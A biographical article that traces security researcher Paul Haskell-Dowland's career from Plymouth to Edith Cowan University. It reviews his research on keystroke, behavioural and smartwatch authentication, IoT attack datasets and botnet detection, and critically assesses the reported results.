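# Paul Haskell-Dowland: his career from Plymouth to Edith Cowan University

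## First degree and doctoral research on recognising users by their typing, 1994 to 2004

Paul Haskell-Dowland is Professor of Cyber Security Practice at Edith Cowan University (ECU) in Perth, Western Australia. Much of his research is on authentication, which means checking that computer users are who they claim to be. He published his earlier papers as Paul Dowland.

According to his own profile at the University of Plymouth's Centre for Security, Communications and Network Research (CSCAN), Haskell-Dowland took a first-class BSc in Computing and Informatics between 1994 and 1998. He gained a postgraduate certificate in university teaching in 2001. He worked on his doctorate at Plymouth from 1998 to 2004, with Steven Furnell as his director of studies. A second supervisor, Paul Reynolds, brought in funding from the mobile phone company Orange.

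### What a login leaves open

Dowland's thesis, *User Authentication and Supervision in Networked Systems* (2004), starts from the problem that passwords and most other login checks verify identity only at the start of a session. In his example of an ordinary office day, a user logs in on arriving, leaves the desk for meetings and lunch, often without locking the screen, and logs out in the evening. Until then, the computer treats anyone who uses it as the person who typed the password. Activity logs may reveal an intruder later, but only after the damage is done. The surveys he cites also found that most computer abuse came from within organisations, where colleagues are well placed to find an unattended computer that is still logged in.

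His remedy is continuous authentication, which means checking identity throughout a session, usually without interrupting the user. This rules out many techniques, because users won't stop work every few minutes to sign their names, and fingerprint and iris readers required extra equipment in 2004. Keystroke analysis, which recognises people by the timing of their typing, needs only the existing keyboard.

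Any such system can make two kinds of mistake, measured by the false acceptance rate (the share of impostors let in) and the false rejection rate (the share of genuine users refused). Stricter settings lower the first and raise the second. Engineers often quote the equal error rate, the point where the two are equal, though a bank and a school would probably want different balances. Dowland uses the standard way of measuring false acceptance but points out a flaw in it. The "impostors" are the other participants in the trial, so nobody tests the system against a stranger.

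### What users said they would accept

Before building anything, Dowland surveyed computer users. He received 175 responses, 148 from about 300 paper questionnaires and 27 from a web version. The respondents were mostly male (80%), mostly under 35 (74%) and at ease with computers, but their password habits were poor. Of the respondents, 34% never changed their passwords and 40% used the same one in several places. Of the 151 who had a computer at work, 31 admitted to using somebody else's password without consent.

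Respondents still preferred the password for logging in, by a wide margin, but the ranking changed for checks during a session. For these checks, only three of the nine methods had more respondents who found them acceptable than unacceptable: keystroke analysis (by 25.5 percentage points), mouse movements (21.8) and face recognition (3.2). This gave him a reason besides low cost to pursue typing.

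Respondents were more divided about monitoring itself than the thesis suggests. In the appendix, 75 people found continuous monitoring acceptable, 49 did not and 40 were unsure. The main text gives the unsure share as 29%, which is closer to the share who said no. Fewer than half of those who answered found monitoring acceptable, so his summary that supervision is "in general, acceptable" is generous. Seventy respondents considered it an invasion of privacy, and 79 would not trust their organisation to use the data only for security.

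About 71% of respondents would spend no more than fifteen minutes setting up a profile, and 29% would tolerate no false rejections at all. A workable system would therefore have to learn a person's typing in the background and rarely reject a legitimate user.

He also tested whether another kind of secret could replace the password. Twenty-seven people enrolled in five methods and returned a month later. Of these, 70% could reproduce their password and 63% an "ImagePIN", a sequence of five pictures that the user clicks in order. Answers to personal questions, such as the name of a first pet, worked for 59%. Only one person got all five word-association answers right. The 70% figure overstates how well people remembered new passwords, because many participants ignored the instruction to invent one. Among those who followed it, 53% succeeded.

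A second trial began with 19 people and lasted ten weeks. The success rate with the ImagePIN rose to 84%, but two thirds of the participants had chosen weak sequences, such as a straight line across the grid or the same picture five times. Neither the pictures nor the questions seemed suitable to replace passwords for everyone. He kept both in reserve as challenges for users whose typing no longer seemed to match their usual pattern.

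### From key presses to a profile

The idea of identifying typists by their rhythm goes back at least to a RAND report of 1980. Most of the studies Dowland reviews asked people to type set text, or to type into a special program, and timed pairs of keys. He wanted to record people doing their normal work in any application, so he wrote a program that ran in the background of Windows, received each key event and passed it on to the intended application. His first version measured time in steps of about 10 milliseconds. This was too coarse for the gaps between keystrokes, which he expected to last 40 to 750 milliseconds, so he switched to a processor counter with a resolution of about a microsecond.

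For each pair of keys, or digraph, the program stored the time between releasing the first key and pressing the second. Typing THE produces two digraphs, T-H and H-E. In the final trial the program also timed runs of three keys, called trigraphs, and whole words from a list of about 200 common ones, which he calls keywords. He presents the trigraph and keyword measures as new, although he cites two earlier works on trigraphs. Combining all three measures has a stronger claim to being new.

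The program discarded gaps longer than 750 milliseconds, which probably meant that the typist had paused. It also discarded gaps below 40 milliseconds in the first trial and 10 in the last, since these could come from two keys struck together. From the remaining timings, he calculated a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the timings scatter) for every digraph, trigraph and keyword that a person had typed. Where the standard deviation exceeded the mean, he trimmed the extreme timings and calculated both again. The resulting table was the user's profile.

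New typing then meets a simple rule. The system accepts a timing *t* if

mean − (*k* × standard deviation) ≤ *t* ≤ mean + (*k* × standard deviation),

where *k* sets how much deviation the system permits. Each accepted timing lowers a running alert level by two and each rejected one raises it by two. A combination missing from the profile can add one, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar combination may point to an unfamiliar typist.

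One profile in the thesis has a mean of 142.8 milliseconds for A followed by C, with a standard deviation of 39.49. If *k* is 0.7, the margin is 27.6 milliseconds and the system accepts anything from 115.2 to 170.4. In an example with invented timings, the alert level starts at 50. An A-C gap of 130 milliseconds is within the accepted range, so the level drops to 48. A gap of 190 is outside it and raises the level back to 50. A pair that is not in the profile then raises it to 51. When the level reaches a threshold, such as 70, the system prompts the user to prove their identity.

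The running total matters because a single timing is weak evidence of who is typing. In the first trial, ten people from his research group ran the program, and six of them produced enough typing for a full comparison. Only 47% to 57% of their digraphs matched their own profiles, and two other people matched one of the six profiles better than its owner did. The accumulated alert level still separated five of the six from every other person in the comparison. However, small differences take time to add up, and an intruder at an open session could use that time.

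### The three-month trial

The final trial began in November 2003 and ran for three months. Its 35 participants came from the research group, Plymouth's psychology department and two companies, TMA Global and the builders John Nicholls. The trial collected about 5.9 million samples, of which 3.4 million were digraphs. Each participant contributed between 15,951 and 353,867 digraphs. Dowland and Furnell presented this work in *A Long-term Trial of Keystroke Profiling using Digraph, Trigraph and Keyword Latencies* (2004) at SEC 2004, the security conference of the International Federation for Information Processing.

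For each participant, Dowland ran all 35 typing logs against the profile and noted the highest alert level each log reached. He fixed the false rejection rate at zero, which meant setting the threshold at the highest level the profile's owner reached. Anyone else whose level stayed below that threshold counted as a false acceptance. The margin was wide for one participant, whose own level peaked at 72 while the nearest other person's peaked at 5,486. For another participant, the two peaks were 50 and 66.

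The table gives the false acceptance rates, averaged over participants, at the best setting for each measure. User 23 had the highest rate for digraphs. User 33 had the highest for trigraphs, at 77.1%, and users 1 and 34 shared the highest for keywords, at 97.1%.

| Measure | Samples | Average, all 35 | Average without the worst five | User 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digraphs | 3,436,054 | 4.9% | 1.7% | 51.4% |
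| Trigraphs | 2,305,283 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 45.7% |
| Keywords | 150,184 | 15.2% | 12.8% | 37.1% |

Pairs of keys, the oldest measure, gave the best results. He attributes the weaker results for trigraphs and keywords to their having fewer samples. That is plausible, since each profile entry needs many timings, but across participants he found no direct relation between the amount of typing and the error rate. Some people's typing seems to be less distinctive, or less consistent, than others'.

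Dropping the worst five participants improves the averages a great deal, but he chose the five after seeing their results. He defends this by arguing that a real system would use keystroke analysis only for people it can tell apart. That design makes sense, but judging by this study, about one in seven of the workforce would need some other check.

The rates in the table don't show how quickly the system challenged impostors. When he applied one threshold of 70 to everybody, using digraphs alone, impostors typed an average of 6,390 digraphs before the system challenged them, compared with 68,755 for genuine users. Results varied widely between impostors. Against one profile, the system challenged 29 of the 34 impostors within 100 digraphs, but another typed more than 40,000 first.

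### Combining the measures

Dowland then combined digraphs, trigraphs and keywords into a single alert level. He left out the five participants with the poorest results and tuned the settings separately for each of the remaining 30. This time he allowed the system to challenge genuine users occasionally, on the assumption that they would pass. On average, impostors now typed 4,759 samples before a challenge and genuine users typed 76,228, though most impostors were challenged after fewer than 200 samples, or roughly two minutes of typing.

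Two minutes is still long enough to do harm. Typing "format" to wipe a disk, for example, produces five digraphs, four trigraphs and one keyword, which he judged too few to trigger a challenge. He proposed a stronger check before the computer runs such commands.

A side experiment with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used only the ten most common digraphs. The network's equal error rate was about 25%, far too high for practical use.

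By 2004 he had also built a working prototype that recorded typing, compared it with a profile in real time and drew the alert level as a moving line on the screen. Separate lines showed digraphs, trigraphs and keywords. When the combined level crossed the threshold, the program registered a challenge. The thesis describes the prototype as coupled with a selection of challenge techniques, but its last chapter leaves the response system to future work, with the ImagePIN and the personal questions as candidates.

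### Does it work for most users?

Dowland concludes in his abstract that keystroke analysis "can be effective for the majority of users". His figures support this in a narrow sense. With digraphs at a slightly stricter setting (*k* = 0.6), 19 of the 35 participants (54%) had a false acceptance rate of zero, and another seven let through a single impostor. Five had rates above 10%, and user 23's reached 68.6%.

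However, the test was easier than real use would be. He checked genuine users against the same typing that had built their profiles, and set the threshold so that none of them would fail. The trial therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly challenge someone the following month, perhaps with a new keyboard or a sprained wrist. A zero rate also means only that the system detected every impostor at some point in a log of thousands of keystrokes. If "effective" means catching an intruder before any damage, it remains unproven that the system was effective for a majority of users. A trial that built profiles from the first two months and tested them on the third would have helped to settle the question.

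He acknowledges other limits. The survey drew mainly on academic staff and students who knew computers well, and he expected the wider public to like monitoring less. Recruiting for the typing trials was hard because some people did not want a program recording their keystrokes and some managers refused permission to install it. Several participants switched the recorder off to type something private and forgot to switch it on again. He wanted a larger and more varied trial, with formal statistical analysis of the results. The thesis also describes the trials inconsistently. Its last chapter gives 34 participants for the final trial instead of 35, and one month for the first trial where an earlier chapter gives three.

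His conclusion is more cautious than the abstract. He writes that typing cannot be the only safeguard and should be part of a wider system that picks suitable checks for each user. He and his colleagues later applied this approach to mobile phones and cloud storage.

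## Research, teaching and work with local firms at Plymouth, 2004 to 2016

Dowland stayed at Plymouth after his doctorate until he moved to Perth in 2016. According to CSCAN, he led the CNET subject group from 2002 to 2015 and co-ordinated the university's Cisco Academy, which teaches computer networking, from 2005 to 2016. He was Associate Head of School for Computing in 2015 and 2016, and had sat on the school's executive since 2009.

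According to the author note on Everand's *Paul Dowland* page, Haskell-Dowland taught network and application security to undergraduates and postgraduates. He also lectured at summer and winter schools in Greece, Spain, Finland and Belgium between 2002 and 2006. A university teaching fellowship in 2008 and 2009 supported his work on online peer assessment, in which students assess each other's work.

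Within CSCAN, Dowland worked most closely with Steven Furnell, his former director of studies, and Nathan Clarke. Clarke and Dowland both finished their doctorates in 2004, and Dowland was the internal examiner for Clarke's. By 2013 Furnell and Clarke were also affiliated with ECU, which Dowland later joined.

Much of their research came from doctoral projects they supervised together, often with Maria Papadaki, a lecturer in network security. CSCAN lists ten doctoral students whom Dowland helped supervise and who finished between 2006 and 2016. The student usually appears first on the resulting papers and Dowland third or fourth, so the findings below are joint work.

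### Logging in with pictures

Dowland's thesis had tested a sequence of pictures as a substitute for the password. Hussain Alsaiari's doctoral project, GOTPass (Graphical One-Time Password), combined pictures with a single-use code. Papadaki directed the project, and Dowland and Furnell also supervised it.

In *Secure Graphical One Time Password (GOTPass)*, Alsaiari, Papadaki and colleagues (2015) start from the problem that strong passwords are hard to remember, which leads people into insecure habits. A thief who has recorded an earlier login can't reuse a one-time code, but banks often issue a separate device to generate these codes. GOTPass was meant to provide them without the device.

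A new user chooses a username, draws a pattern on a four-by-four grid and picks one picture from each of four themes. At each login the user redraws the pattern and then sees 16 pictures, including two of the four chosen earlier. Each row and column has a random four-digit code at its edge. Without clicking on the two pictures, the user types a code for each, taken from the top or left edge as instructed at registration.

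The eight digits give less protection than they might seem to, because all the codes are visible. Anyone who gets past the pattern has at most 64 pairs to try (eight codes, each followed by any of the eight), so a limit on failed attempts would matter a good deal.

To test the scheme's security, 81 participants played the attacker. Some guessed, some watched a login over the user's shoulder, and some compared several login screens to see which pictures recurred. Of 690 attempts, 23 succeeded (3.3%). Plymouth University's *Images and codes could provide secure alternative to multiple device password systems* describes only eight of these as genuine and attributes the other 15 to coincidence. The fairer count is 23, because a lucky guess still opens the account.

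The usability study in *Graphical One-Time Password (GOTPass)*, by Alsaiari, Papadaki and colleagues (2016), also had 81 participants. The 63 men and 18 women were mostly staff and students at the university. They came to a laboratory on the first day, a week later and a month later, and each time everyone logged in correctly five times within the ten attempts allowed. Of 1,302 attempts, 1,215 succeeded (93%). A successful login took 24.5 seconds on average, and creating an account took 134 seconds.

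The 93% includes repeated logins within a few minutes of each other, which are a poor test of memory. First attempts are a better test. After a week, 85% of participants got in at the first attempt, and after a month, 81% did. Most failures came from typing the wrong codes or putting them in the wrong order.

In the final questionnaire, 98% of participants supported the idea. They were paid volunteers who did every session with the researcher in the room, so that figure probably overstates the scheme's appeal. Each participant also had only one GOTPass account to remember, whereas a real user might have several. Alsaiari and colleagues recommended a field study, faster logins and tests on handheld devices.

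### Recognising phone owners by their habits

A stronger login does not protect a session that is already open, which was the problem Dowland had tackled with keystroke analysis. Fudong Li worked on the same problem for mobile phones in a doctorate supervised by Clarke, Papadaki and Dowland. He used behaviour profiling, which recognises a user or detects misuse from habits such as which applications are used, when and where. *Misuse Detection for Mobile Devices Using Behaviour Profiling* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) described an early version, and a fuller study followed in 2014.

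For *Active Authentication for Mobile Devices Utilising Behaviour Profiling*, Li, Clarke and colleagues used records that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected from volunteers' phones. They took four weeks of data from October and November 2004, covering 76 users and 101 applications. The records showed which application someone had opened and their rough location, based on the nearest phone mast. For calls and text messages, the records also included the other person's number.

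To score an event, the system takes each feature, such as the number dialled, and works out what share of the owner's past events had the same value. It then averages these shares and subtracts the average from one. In an invented example, 30% of an owner's calls go to a certain number and 50% are made from a certain place. A call to that number from that place scores 1 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. If the score reaches a threshold set for that owner, the system raises an alarm.

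In a preliminary test on 20 users' calls, the number and the place together gave an equal error rate of 11%, but adding the time and length of the call raised it to 20.1%. A neural network did slightly better than the simple rule, at 10.5%, but needed at least twice the computing power, so the researchers kept the rule.

The system reduced errors by updating each profile daily from the owner's recent activity and by evaluating several events together, so that one unusual call would have little effect. The table shows the equal error rates with and without this grouping.

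| Phone use | Users | One event at a time | Several events together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, without details of what the user did | 76 | 21.1% | 13.5% (six events) |
| Calls | 71 | 8.8% | 5.4% (six events) |
| Text messages | 22 | 5.7% | 2.2% (three events) |
| All of these combined | 76 | 17.4% | 9.8% (six events) |

Li and colleagues then simulated a complete security system. It kept a running score from −3 to +3, which rose when behaviour matched the user's profile and fell when it did not. Ordinary applications opened unless the score dropped below −2, while sensitive ones required at least +2. A user whose score was too low had to answer a security question, and three wrong answers locked the phone. The simulation built the first profiles from two weeks of activity and tested them on the next two, which made it a fairer test than Dowland's keystroke trial.

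Judging each event on its own gave a false rejection rate of 11.45% and a false acceptance rate of 4.17%. Owners who were falsely rejected would have had to answer a security question, so they would have opened applications without interruption about 89% of the time. Li and colleagues compared this with an easy standard to beat, a phone that requires a PIN before every use of an application.

The results were much worse for sensitive applications, which were represented by text messages. Even at the most lenient setting, the system would have challenged the owner before 74.8% of texts, though it let no impostor through. Judging three events together gave the best overall rates, 11.24% for false rejections and 4.09% for false acceptances, but for texts alone, false rejections rose to 77% and false acceptances to 15.29%. Texts made up only 4.3% of the activity, so they had little effect on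 the overall rates.

The method relied heavily on the places people visited to tell them apart. It should therefore detect a stranger who steals a phone and takes it across town, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a coworker who borrows the phone at the next desk. The data were also about a decade old by 2014 and came from phones with few applications. Li and colleagues expected modern users to be easier to distinguish, but they had no recent data to test this and had yet to build a working prototype.

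### Supervising exams from a distance

The third project applied continuous authentication to online examinations. Plymouth wanted more distance-learning students, but they still had to travel to a supervised room for formal exams. Clarke, Dowland and Furnell (2013), in *The Evaluation of a Biometric-Based Identification System for Remote-Based Exam Invigilation*, argued that remote exams would save students and tutors time and money. Dowland's list of grants includes a teaching fellowship for the work in 2012 and 2013.

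In an exam, unlike an ordinary login, the genuine user may be helping the impostor. A candidate can enter a password or give a fingerprint and then let someone else take the exam. In *E-Invigilator*, Clarke, Dowland and Furnell (2013) therefore proposed checking identity throughout the exam, at moments the candidate could not predict.

Their prototype ran in a web browser alongside whatever software delivered the exam. It first took a set of pictures of the candidate's face, then compared them with others taken through the webcam during the exam. Afterwards the examiner saw a list of candidates marked in traffic-light colours and could open the pictures that had failed. The design also allowed for voice recognition and keystroke analysis, but the cost of development limited the prototype to face recognition.

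The prototype captured and uploaded pictures without disturbing the exam software. This was a technical check without a trial group of candidates, so it produced no error rates or evidence of how students would feel about the camera. Clarke and colleagues were also unsure how many simultaneous exams a server could handle. The team wanted stronger performance from methods such as typing analysis, because an examiner can check a doubtful photograph by eye but not a doubtful typing rhythm. Recognising the right face also cannot rule out a helper sitting out of shot.

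Salam Ketab, a doctoral student, continued the work with Clarke and Dowland. Their paper *E-Invigilation of E-Assessments* (2015) described a modular system that could add mouse movements, writing style and iris recognition, with different checks for essays and multiple-choice tests. Ketab's doctorate, completed in 2017 after Dowland had left Plymouth, included the trials with participants that the 2013 study lacked.

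### Local companies and a plankton database

Dowland's applied work included Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, a British scheme in which a graduate works inside a company on a particular project with support from a university (Business Cornwall, *Trio of businesses launch KTPs*, 2018). CSCAN lists three of these partnerships among his grants, along with two projects under the earlier Teaching Company Scheme.

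One of the earlier projects placed a graduate with John Nicholls, the Cornish builders whose staff also took part in Haskell-Dowland's keystroke trial. It ran from 2002 to 2004 and was worth £97,653. A £99,044 partnership with Corpdata in Exeter followed from 2004 to 2006. Later partners were Westland Geo Projects in Bude and Essential 6 in Paignton.

The five projects total about £505,000, but the entries may contain errors. CSCAN gives the same sum, £109,633, for Westland in 2008 and Essential 6 in 2015, which may be a copying error. It also names the Department of Trade and Industry as the funder of both, although the government abolished that department in 2007. CSCAN lists no results for any of the five. Outside these schemes, the Cornwall Development Company paid £48,048 for a network monitoring project between 2013 and 2015.

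He also worked on plankton databases for marine scientists, work that had little to do with security. The Sir Alister Hardy Foundation for Ocean Science (SAHFOS) ran a long-standing survey that collects plankton with recorders towed behind ships. In 2002 it paid £4,000 for the development of WinCPR, a database of North Sea plankton. From 2004 to 2006, a £49,349 grant from the Natural Environment Research Council funded a database and browser for North Atlantic plankton, on CD and on the web. SAHFOS made him an honorary fellow in 2005 for his work on WinCPR and renewed the fellowship in 2015.

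### Conferences, examining and a pocket guide

Dowland helped to organise the International Network Conference, starting with its 2000 meeting in Plymouth. He chaired the organising committee for the five meetings from 2006 to 2014, including those in Heidelberg in 2010 and Port Elizabeth, South Africa, in 2012. CSCAN places the 2016 meeting in Frankfurt in one list and in Plymouth in another. Frankfurt is more likely, because a related security symposium met there on the same days, and the two events had shared dates and a city in 2014.

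He was also an external examiner for computing courses at Reading from 2007 to 2011 and at Glasgow from 2014 to 2016, checking the standards of their degrees.

Dowland also reached people outside universities through a book and a series of events. *E-mail Security* (Furnell and Dowland, 2010) is a 118-page pocket guide for organisations that run or depend on e-mail, covering the main risks and the case for good policies and safeguards. Dowland could draw on his experience of running and securing e-mail services for CSCAN. From September 2012 he helped to organise Secure South West, a series of security events in Plymouth. He spoke at the first on practical security and digital forensics, and at the sixth, in February 2016, on how attackers exploit weaknesses. The seventh took place that October.

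## Posts and research at Edith Cowan University, 2016 to 2026

Haskell-Dowland probably moved to Perth in the last months of 2016. He was still helping to organise Secure South West in Plymouth that October. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) made him a senior member in December, and a shared ECU grant began in March 2017. His profile on The Conversation also gives 2016 as the start of his ECU post. It lists him as Associate Head for Computing at Plymouth from 2000, but he was only two years into his doctorate then, so CSCAN's dates of 2015 and 2016 are more plausible.

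### Associate dean and professor

He arrived as Associate Dean for Computing and Security in the School of Science. An associate dean is a senior academic who manages part of a school or faculty for its dean, usually while still teaching and doing research. The role may cover a group of subjects, as in his first post, or one task across all of them. He is now Associate Dean for International and Strategic Partnerships. Judging by the title, he looks after the school's links with overseas universities and outside organisations.

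At first he was an associate professor. The Journal of Information Warfare's undated profile, *Paul Haskell-Dowland*, lists him at that rank and as still an associate member of CSCAN. It may date from about 2019, when the journal published a paper he co-wrote on recognising cloud storage users by their habits. The Conversation's profile lists him as Professor of Cyber Security Practice. The latest item it mentions is a ranking from 2021, so he probably held that title by about 2022.

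The start date of his second associate deanship is less clear. CSCAN still listed him in the computing post in April 2024. Edith Cowan University's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland honoured as ACS Fellow*, a news item about an honour he received in December 2024, also gives the computing title, as does Scimex's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*, a profile for journalists last updated on 13 October 2025. However, the university's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*, a speaker page for a 2024 event, gives the partnerships title. The university may have edited that page after the event.

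Haskell-Dowland changed posts at some point between 2024 and 2026, and his current staff page, Edith Cowan University's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*, lists the partnerships title. The Scimex profile is weak evidence that he still held the computing post in October 2025, because out-of-date biographies are easily copied from one page to the next. ECU's news item, for example, described him as a working group coordinator for an international committee that he had chaired since 2022.

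### Training programmes and shared grants

Haskell-Dowland is named on ECU grants and contracts worth more than A$7 million. These were shared projects, and for most of the large ones neither ECU nor CSCAN specifies his role. The table shows the main grants and contracts.

| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Sum (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Centre of Cyber Security Excellence | Federal education department | 2017–2021 | 950,287 |
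| Training for incident analysts | Department of Defence | 2021–2022 | 1,884,774 |
| Training for incident analysts | Department of Defence | 2022–2023 | 1,945,356 |
| Two postdoctoral research posts | Cyber Security Research Centre | 2019–2022 | 1,001,915 |
| Augmenting Cyber Defence Capability | Cyber Security Research Centre | 2022–2024 | 885,000 |
| Privacy and security in connected transport | iMOVE | 2024–2026 | 448,400 |

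More than half of this money paid for the Defence training. An incident analyst investigates a suspected attack on a network to work out what happened and how far the damage has spread. CSCAN does not record how many people took the courses or what they did afterwards.

The Cyber Security Research Centre is the company behind the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, which brought universities, companies and government agencies together for research. ECU's speaker page says Haskell-Dowland "played a key role" in this A$139 million centre. CSCAN describes him more specifically as a theme lead who co-ordinated several of its projects. CSCAN lists nine of the centre's projects, which total about A$2.7 million, or 2% of the A$139 million. They include the two postdoctoral posts, a doctoral scholarship on how attention fades among people who monitor networks, a master's scholarship on decoy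 computers that attract attackers, and a small study of what hacking victims go through.

The transport project is about cooperative intelligent transport systems, in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange data, for example to warn drivers of a hazard. These messages can reveal where people travel, and a forged message could mislead a driver. According to iMOVE's *Privacy and cybersecurity elements for operational C-ITS*, the researchers would analyse the threats, study experience from other countries, and develop and test security procedures. They planned to use data from an earlier trial in Ipswich, Queensland, which had recorded detailed vehicle locations, and to fill any gaps with simulated models.

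CSCAN gives his role more clearly for some smaller grants. In 2017 he co-led an A$66,402 project to interest girls and women from poorer backgrounds in computing and security degrees. He was also a co-investigator in a study of security in buildings with automated controls, for which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, paid A$79,339. Some of the sums are uncertain, because CSCAN's list and Edith Cowan University's differ in places. For a state-funded study of the security risks of working from home, CSCAN lists A$135,554 and the university lists A$100,000.

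### Recognising people by the way they move

Haskell-Dowland continued to work with his Plymouth colleagues after the move. With Nathan Clarke, Fudong Li and their doctoral students, he published papers on identifying people by their heart rate, body temperature and use of cloud storage. The longest-running of these projects used a smartwatch's motion sensors to authenticate the wearer continuously. The first papers on it appeared in 2016, and AL-Naffakh (2020) wrote a Plymouth thesis on it, *Activity-Based User Authentication Using Smartwatches*, supervised by Clarke, Haskell-Dowland and Li.

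The journal version, *Real-world continuous smartwatch-based user authentication* (Al-Naffakh, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), compared a laboratory test with everyday life. Haskell-Dowland is the last of its four authors. In the laboratory, 60 people wore a Microsoft Band 2 on two days within three weeks while they walked at normal and fast speeds, typed on a computer and on a phone, and played the phone game Candy Crush Saga. Thirty of them then wore the watch during their usual activities for at least four hours a day over ten days, which produced about 1,200 hours of recordings.

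The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second samples and calculated up to 88 measures from each sensor, such as the average acceleration and how widely it varied. For each wearer, they ranked the measures by how seldom other people's averages fell within that wearer's normal range. They then trained a small neural network on the top-ranked measures to tell the wearer from everyone else. The network needed only ten measures for some wearers and more than 80 for others.

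With one model per person for all daily activities, the network had an equal error rate of 24.5%, too high to be useful in practice. The researchers therefore sorted the samples into normal walking, fast walking and everything else. They identified walking by strong, regular peaks in the signal, and used the height of the peaks to separate fast walking from normal. With a separate model for each group, the error rates fell sharply.

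| Activity | Laboratory | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| Fast walking | 1.31% | 0.70% |
| Playing a phone game | 2.30% | – |
| Typing on a phone | 2.66% | – |
| Typing on a computer | 3.85% | – |
| Everything except walking | – | 4.77% |

Al-Naffakh and colleagues give 0.7% as their best real-life result, but it applies only to fast walking, which made up about 8% of the samples. About three quarters of the samples involved no walking, and the rate for those was 4.77%. The average weighted by number of samples is roughly 4%, still a large improvement on 24.5%.

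The laboratory figures come from models trained on the first day's data and tested on the second's, a fairer test than Haskell-Dowland's keystroke trial. The final error rates may still be slightly too low, because the researchers chose the number of measures that gave each person the lowest error and split the data only into training and test sets, leaving none to check that choice. Using the same number of measures for everyone raised the daily-life rates only a little, to 3.55% for normal walking, 0.92% for fast walking and 5.31% for the rest.

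Continuous recording also drained the watch's battery noticeably. The 30 people in the daily-life test had an average age of 24. Ten days is too short to show how a person's movements change over months. Al-Naffakh and colleagues saw the watch as one source of evidence within a larger system, much as Haskell-Dowland had concluded about typing in 2004.

### Attacks on networked devices

At ECU, Haskell-Dowland also joined studies of the "internet of things", the devices besides ordinary computers that connect to a network. Some of these are medical devices. Researchers who want to detect attacks on them need examples to learn from, but most hospital data is not public because of privacy concerns.

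Edith Cowan University's *An investigation of vulnerabilities in Internet of Health Things (IoHT)* outlines a project to set up a network of internet-connected health devices, look for weaknesses and turn the results into a public dataset. Haskell-Dowland was one of the project's researchers. Ahmed, Sikos and Haskell-Dowland (2020) released the data in *ECU-IoHT*, which they had collected by attacking the test network in several ways.

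A year later, *ECU-IoHT* (Ahmed, Byreddy and colleagues, 2021), with Haskell-Dowland as the last of five authors, used the dataset to compare common methods of detecting unusual traffic. Nearest-neighbour methods, which flag a record when it lies far from the records most similar to it, identified attacks better than methods based on clustering, statistics or kernels (mathematical measures of similarity). The ranking comes from staged attacks on one test network, so another method might work better in a hospital with different equipment. The dataset's main value is that other researchers can test their own methods on it. Ahmed and colleagues knew of no other public dataset of its kind.

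Attackers can also take over networked devices and use them to attack others. A group of devices controlled by one attacker is called a botnet. The Mirai botnet infected more than 140,000 devices by trying common factory passwords, and it usually infected only one device on each network. Older detectors were designed for office computers, where an infection was expected to spread across the whole network.

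Woodiss-Field, Johnstone and Haskell-Dowland (2024), in *Examination of Traditional Botnet Detection on IoT-Based Bots*, expected three of these older detectors to fail on the newer botnets. Haskell-Dowland is the third of the three authors. The detectors work in different ways:

- BotMiner looks for devices that both set off security alerts and share patterns of traffic.
- BotProbe replays a suspected command to a device and checks whether it responds in the same way as before.
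- BotHunter matches alerts to the usual stages of an infection.

BotMiner and BotProbe had no public versions, so the researchers rebuilt them from published descriptions. They simulated 50 networks, 20 with ordinary computers and 30 with internet-of-things devices, and ran each simulation five times. Each network had 10 or 100 devices, or 500 in some of the internet-of-things networks, and none, one or three of the devices were infected. In half of the networks, an uninfected device malfunctioned and flooded another with messages, which looked much like an attack.

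BotMiner found every infected device in every simulation. Its scoring rule suggests why a lone infection did not escape it. With the equal weights that the researchers used, a device's score is

sum of |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ| + sum of |Aᵢ ∩ Cₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Cₖ|.

Each A is a group of devices with the same type of alert, and each C is a group with similar traffic. The first sum compares groups for different types of alert, and the second compares alert groups with traffic groups. Each fraction is the number of devices in both groups divided by the number in either. A device counts as infected if its score reaches 1. If a device is the only member of both an alert group and a traffic group, the fraction is 1/1, which is enough for the device to count as infected.

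Because of the same arithmetic, BotMiner could mistake a malfunctioning device for an infected one, and it did raise false alarms in most of the set-ups that included a malfunctioning device. The published rates make these errors look smaller on large networks. With one device infected by the Mirai-like botnet, BotMiner correctly cleared 88.9% of uninfected devices on a network of 10 and 99.8% on a network of 500, but both figures amount to one false alarm per run.

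BotProbe never flagged a healthy device, but it worked only on botnets that sent commands through Internet Relay Chat, an old chat system. There, it found the infected device whenever there was only one. When three internet-of-things devices were infected, it found between 47% and 80% of them on average, depending on the set-up. BotHunter found no infected devices on either kind of network. Woodiss-Field and colleagues suggest that BotHunter needed to detect the infection as it happened, and the simulations left that stage out.

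Woodiss-Field and colleagues conclude that older detectors can find botnets on the internet of things. The evidence for BotMiner is good on the simulated networks, but these resembled a factory full of similar devices more than a home. The only test with household equipment combined recordings of a real Mirai infection with recordings of an Amazon Echo, a Philips Hue device and a smart door lock. The researchers used recordings of these three from different time periods to represent nine healthy devices. BotMiner detected the infected device but also flagged four of the nine healthy ones, and a homeowner would soon ignore a detector with so many false alarms. The researchers propose using BotProbe to check the devices BotMiner flags, which would suit only botnets that send commands out to their devices.

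Haskell-Dowland's most recent work in this area concerns the electricity grid, where sensors often send measurements of voltage, current and frequency without encryption. *A Physically Unclonable Function Authentication Protocol to Secure IEEE C37.118 Communications* (2026), by Griffiths, Ahmed and colleagues, with Haskell-Dowland as the last of four authors, describes a protocol that uses tiny manufacturing differences in each device as a fingerprint. This lets a sensor and the computer receiving its data identify each other and agree on an encryption key. On a small test network with simulated grid devices, the protocol stopped attempts to alter the measurements and to tamper with the sensor's clock.

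### Teenagers on online age checks

Haskell-Dowland was also the last of six authors on *Australian teen voices on age verification and age assurance measures* (Woodley, See and colleagues, 2025), which the Australian Research Council funded. The researchers interviewed Australians aged 11 to 17 about online age checks meant to keep them away from pornography and social media. In a submission to the Australian government on what appears to be the same project, Woodley and Green (2024) report that they and their colleagues interviewed 30 teenagers and spoke to 19 of them again a year later.

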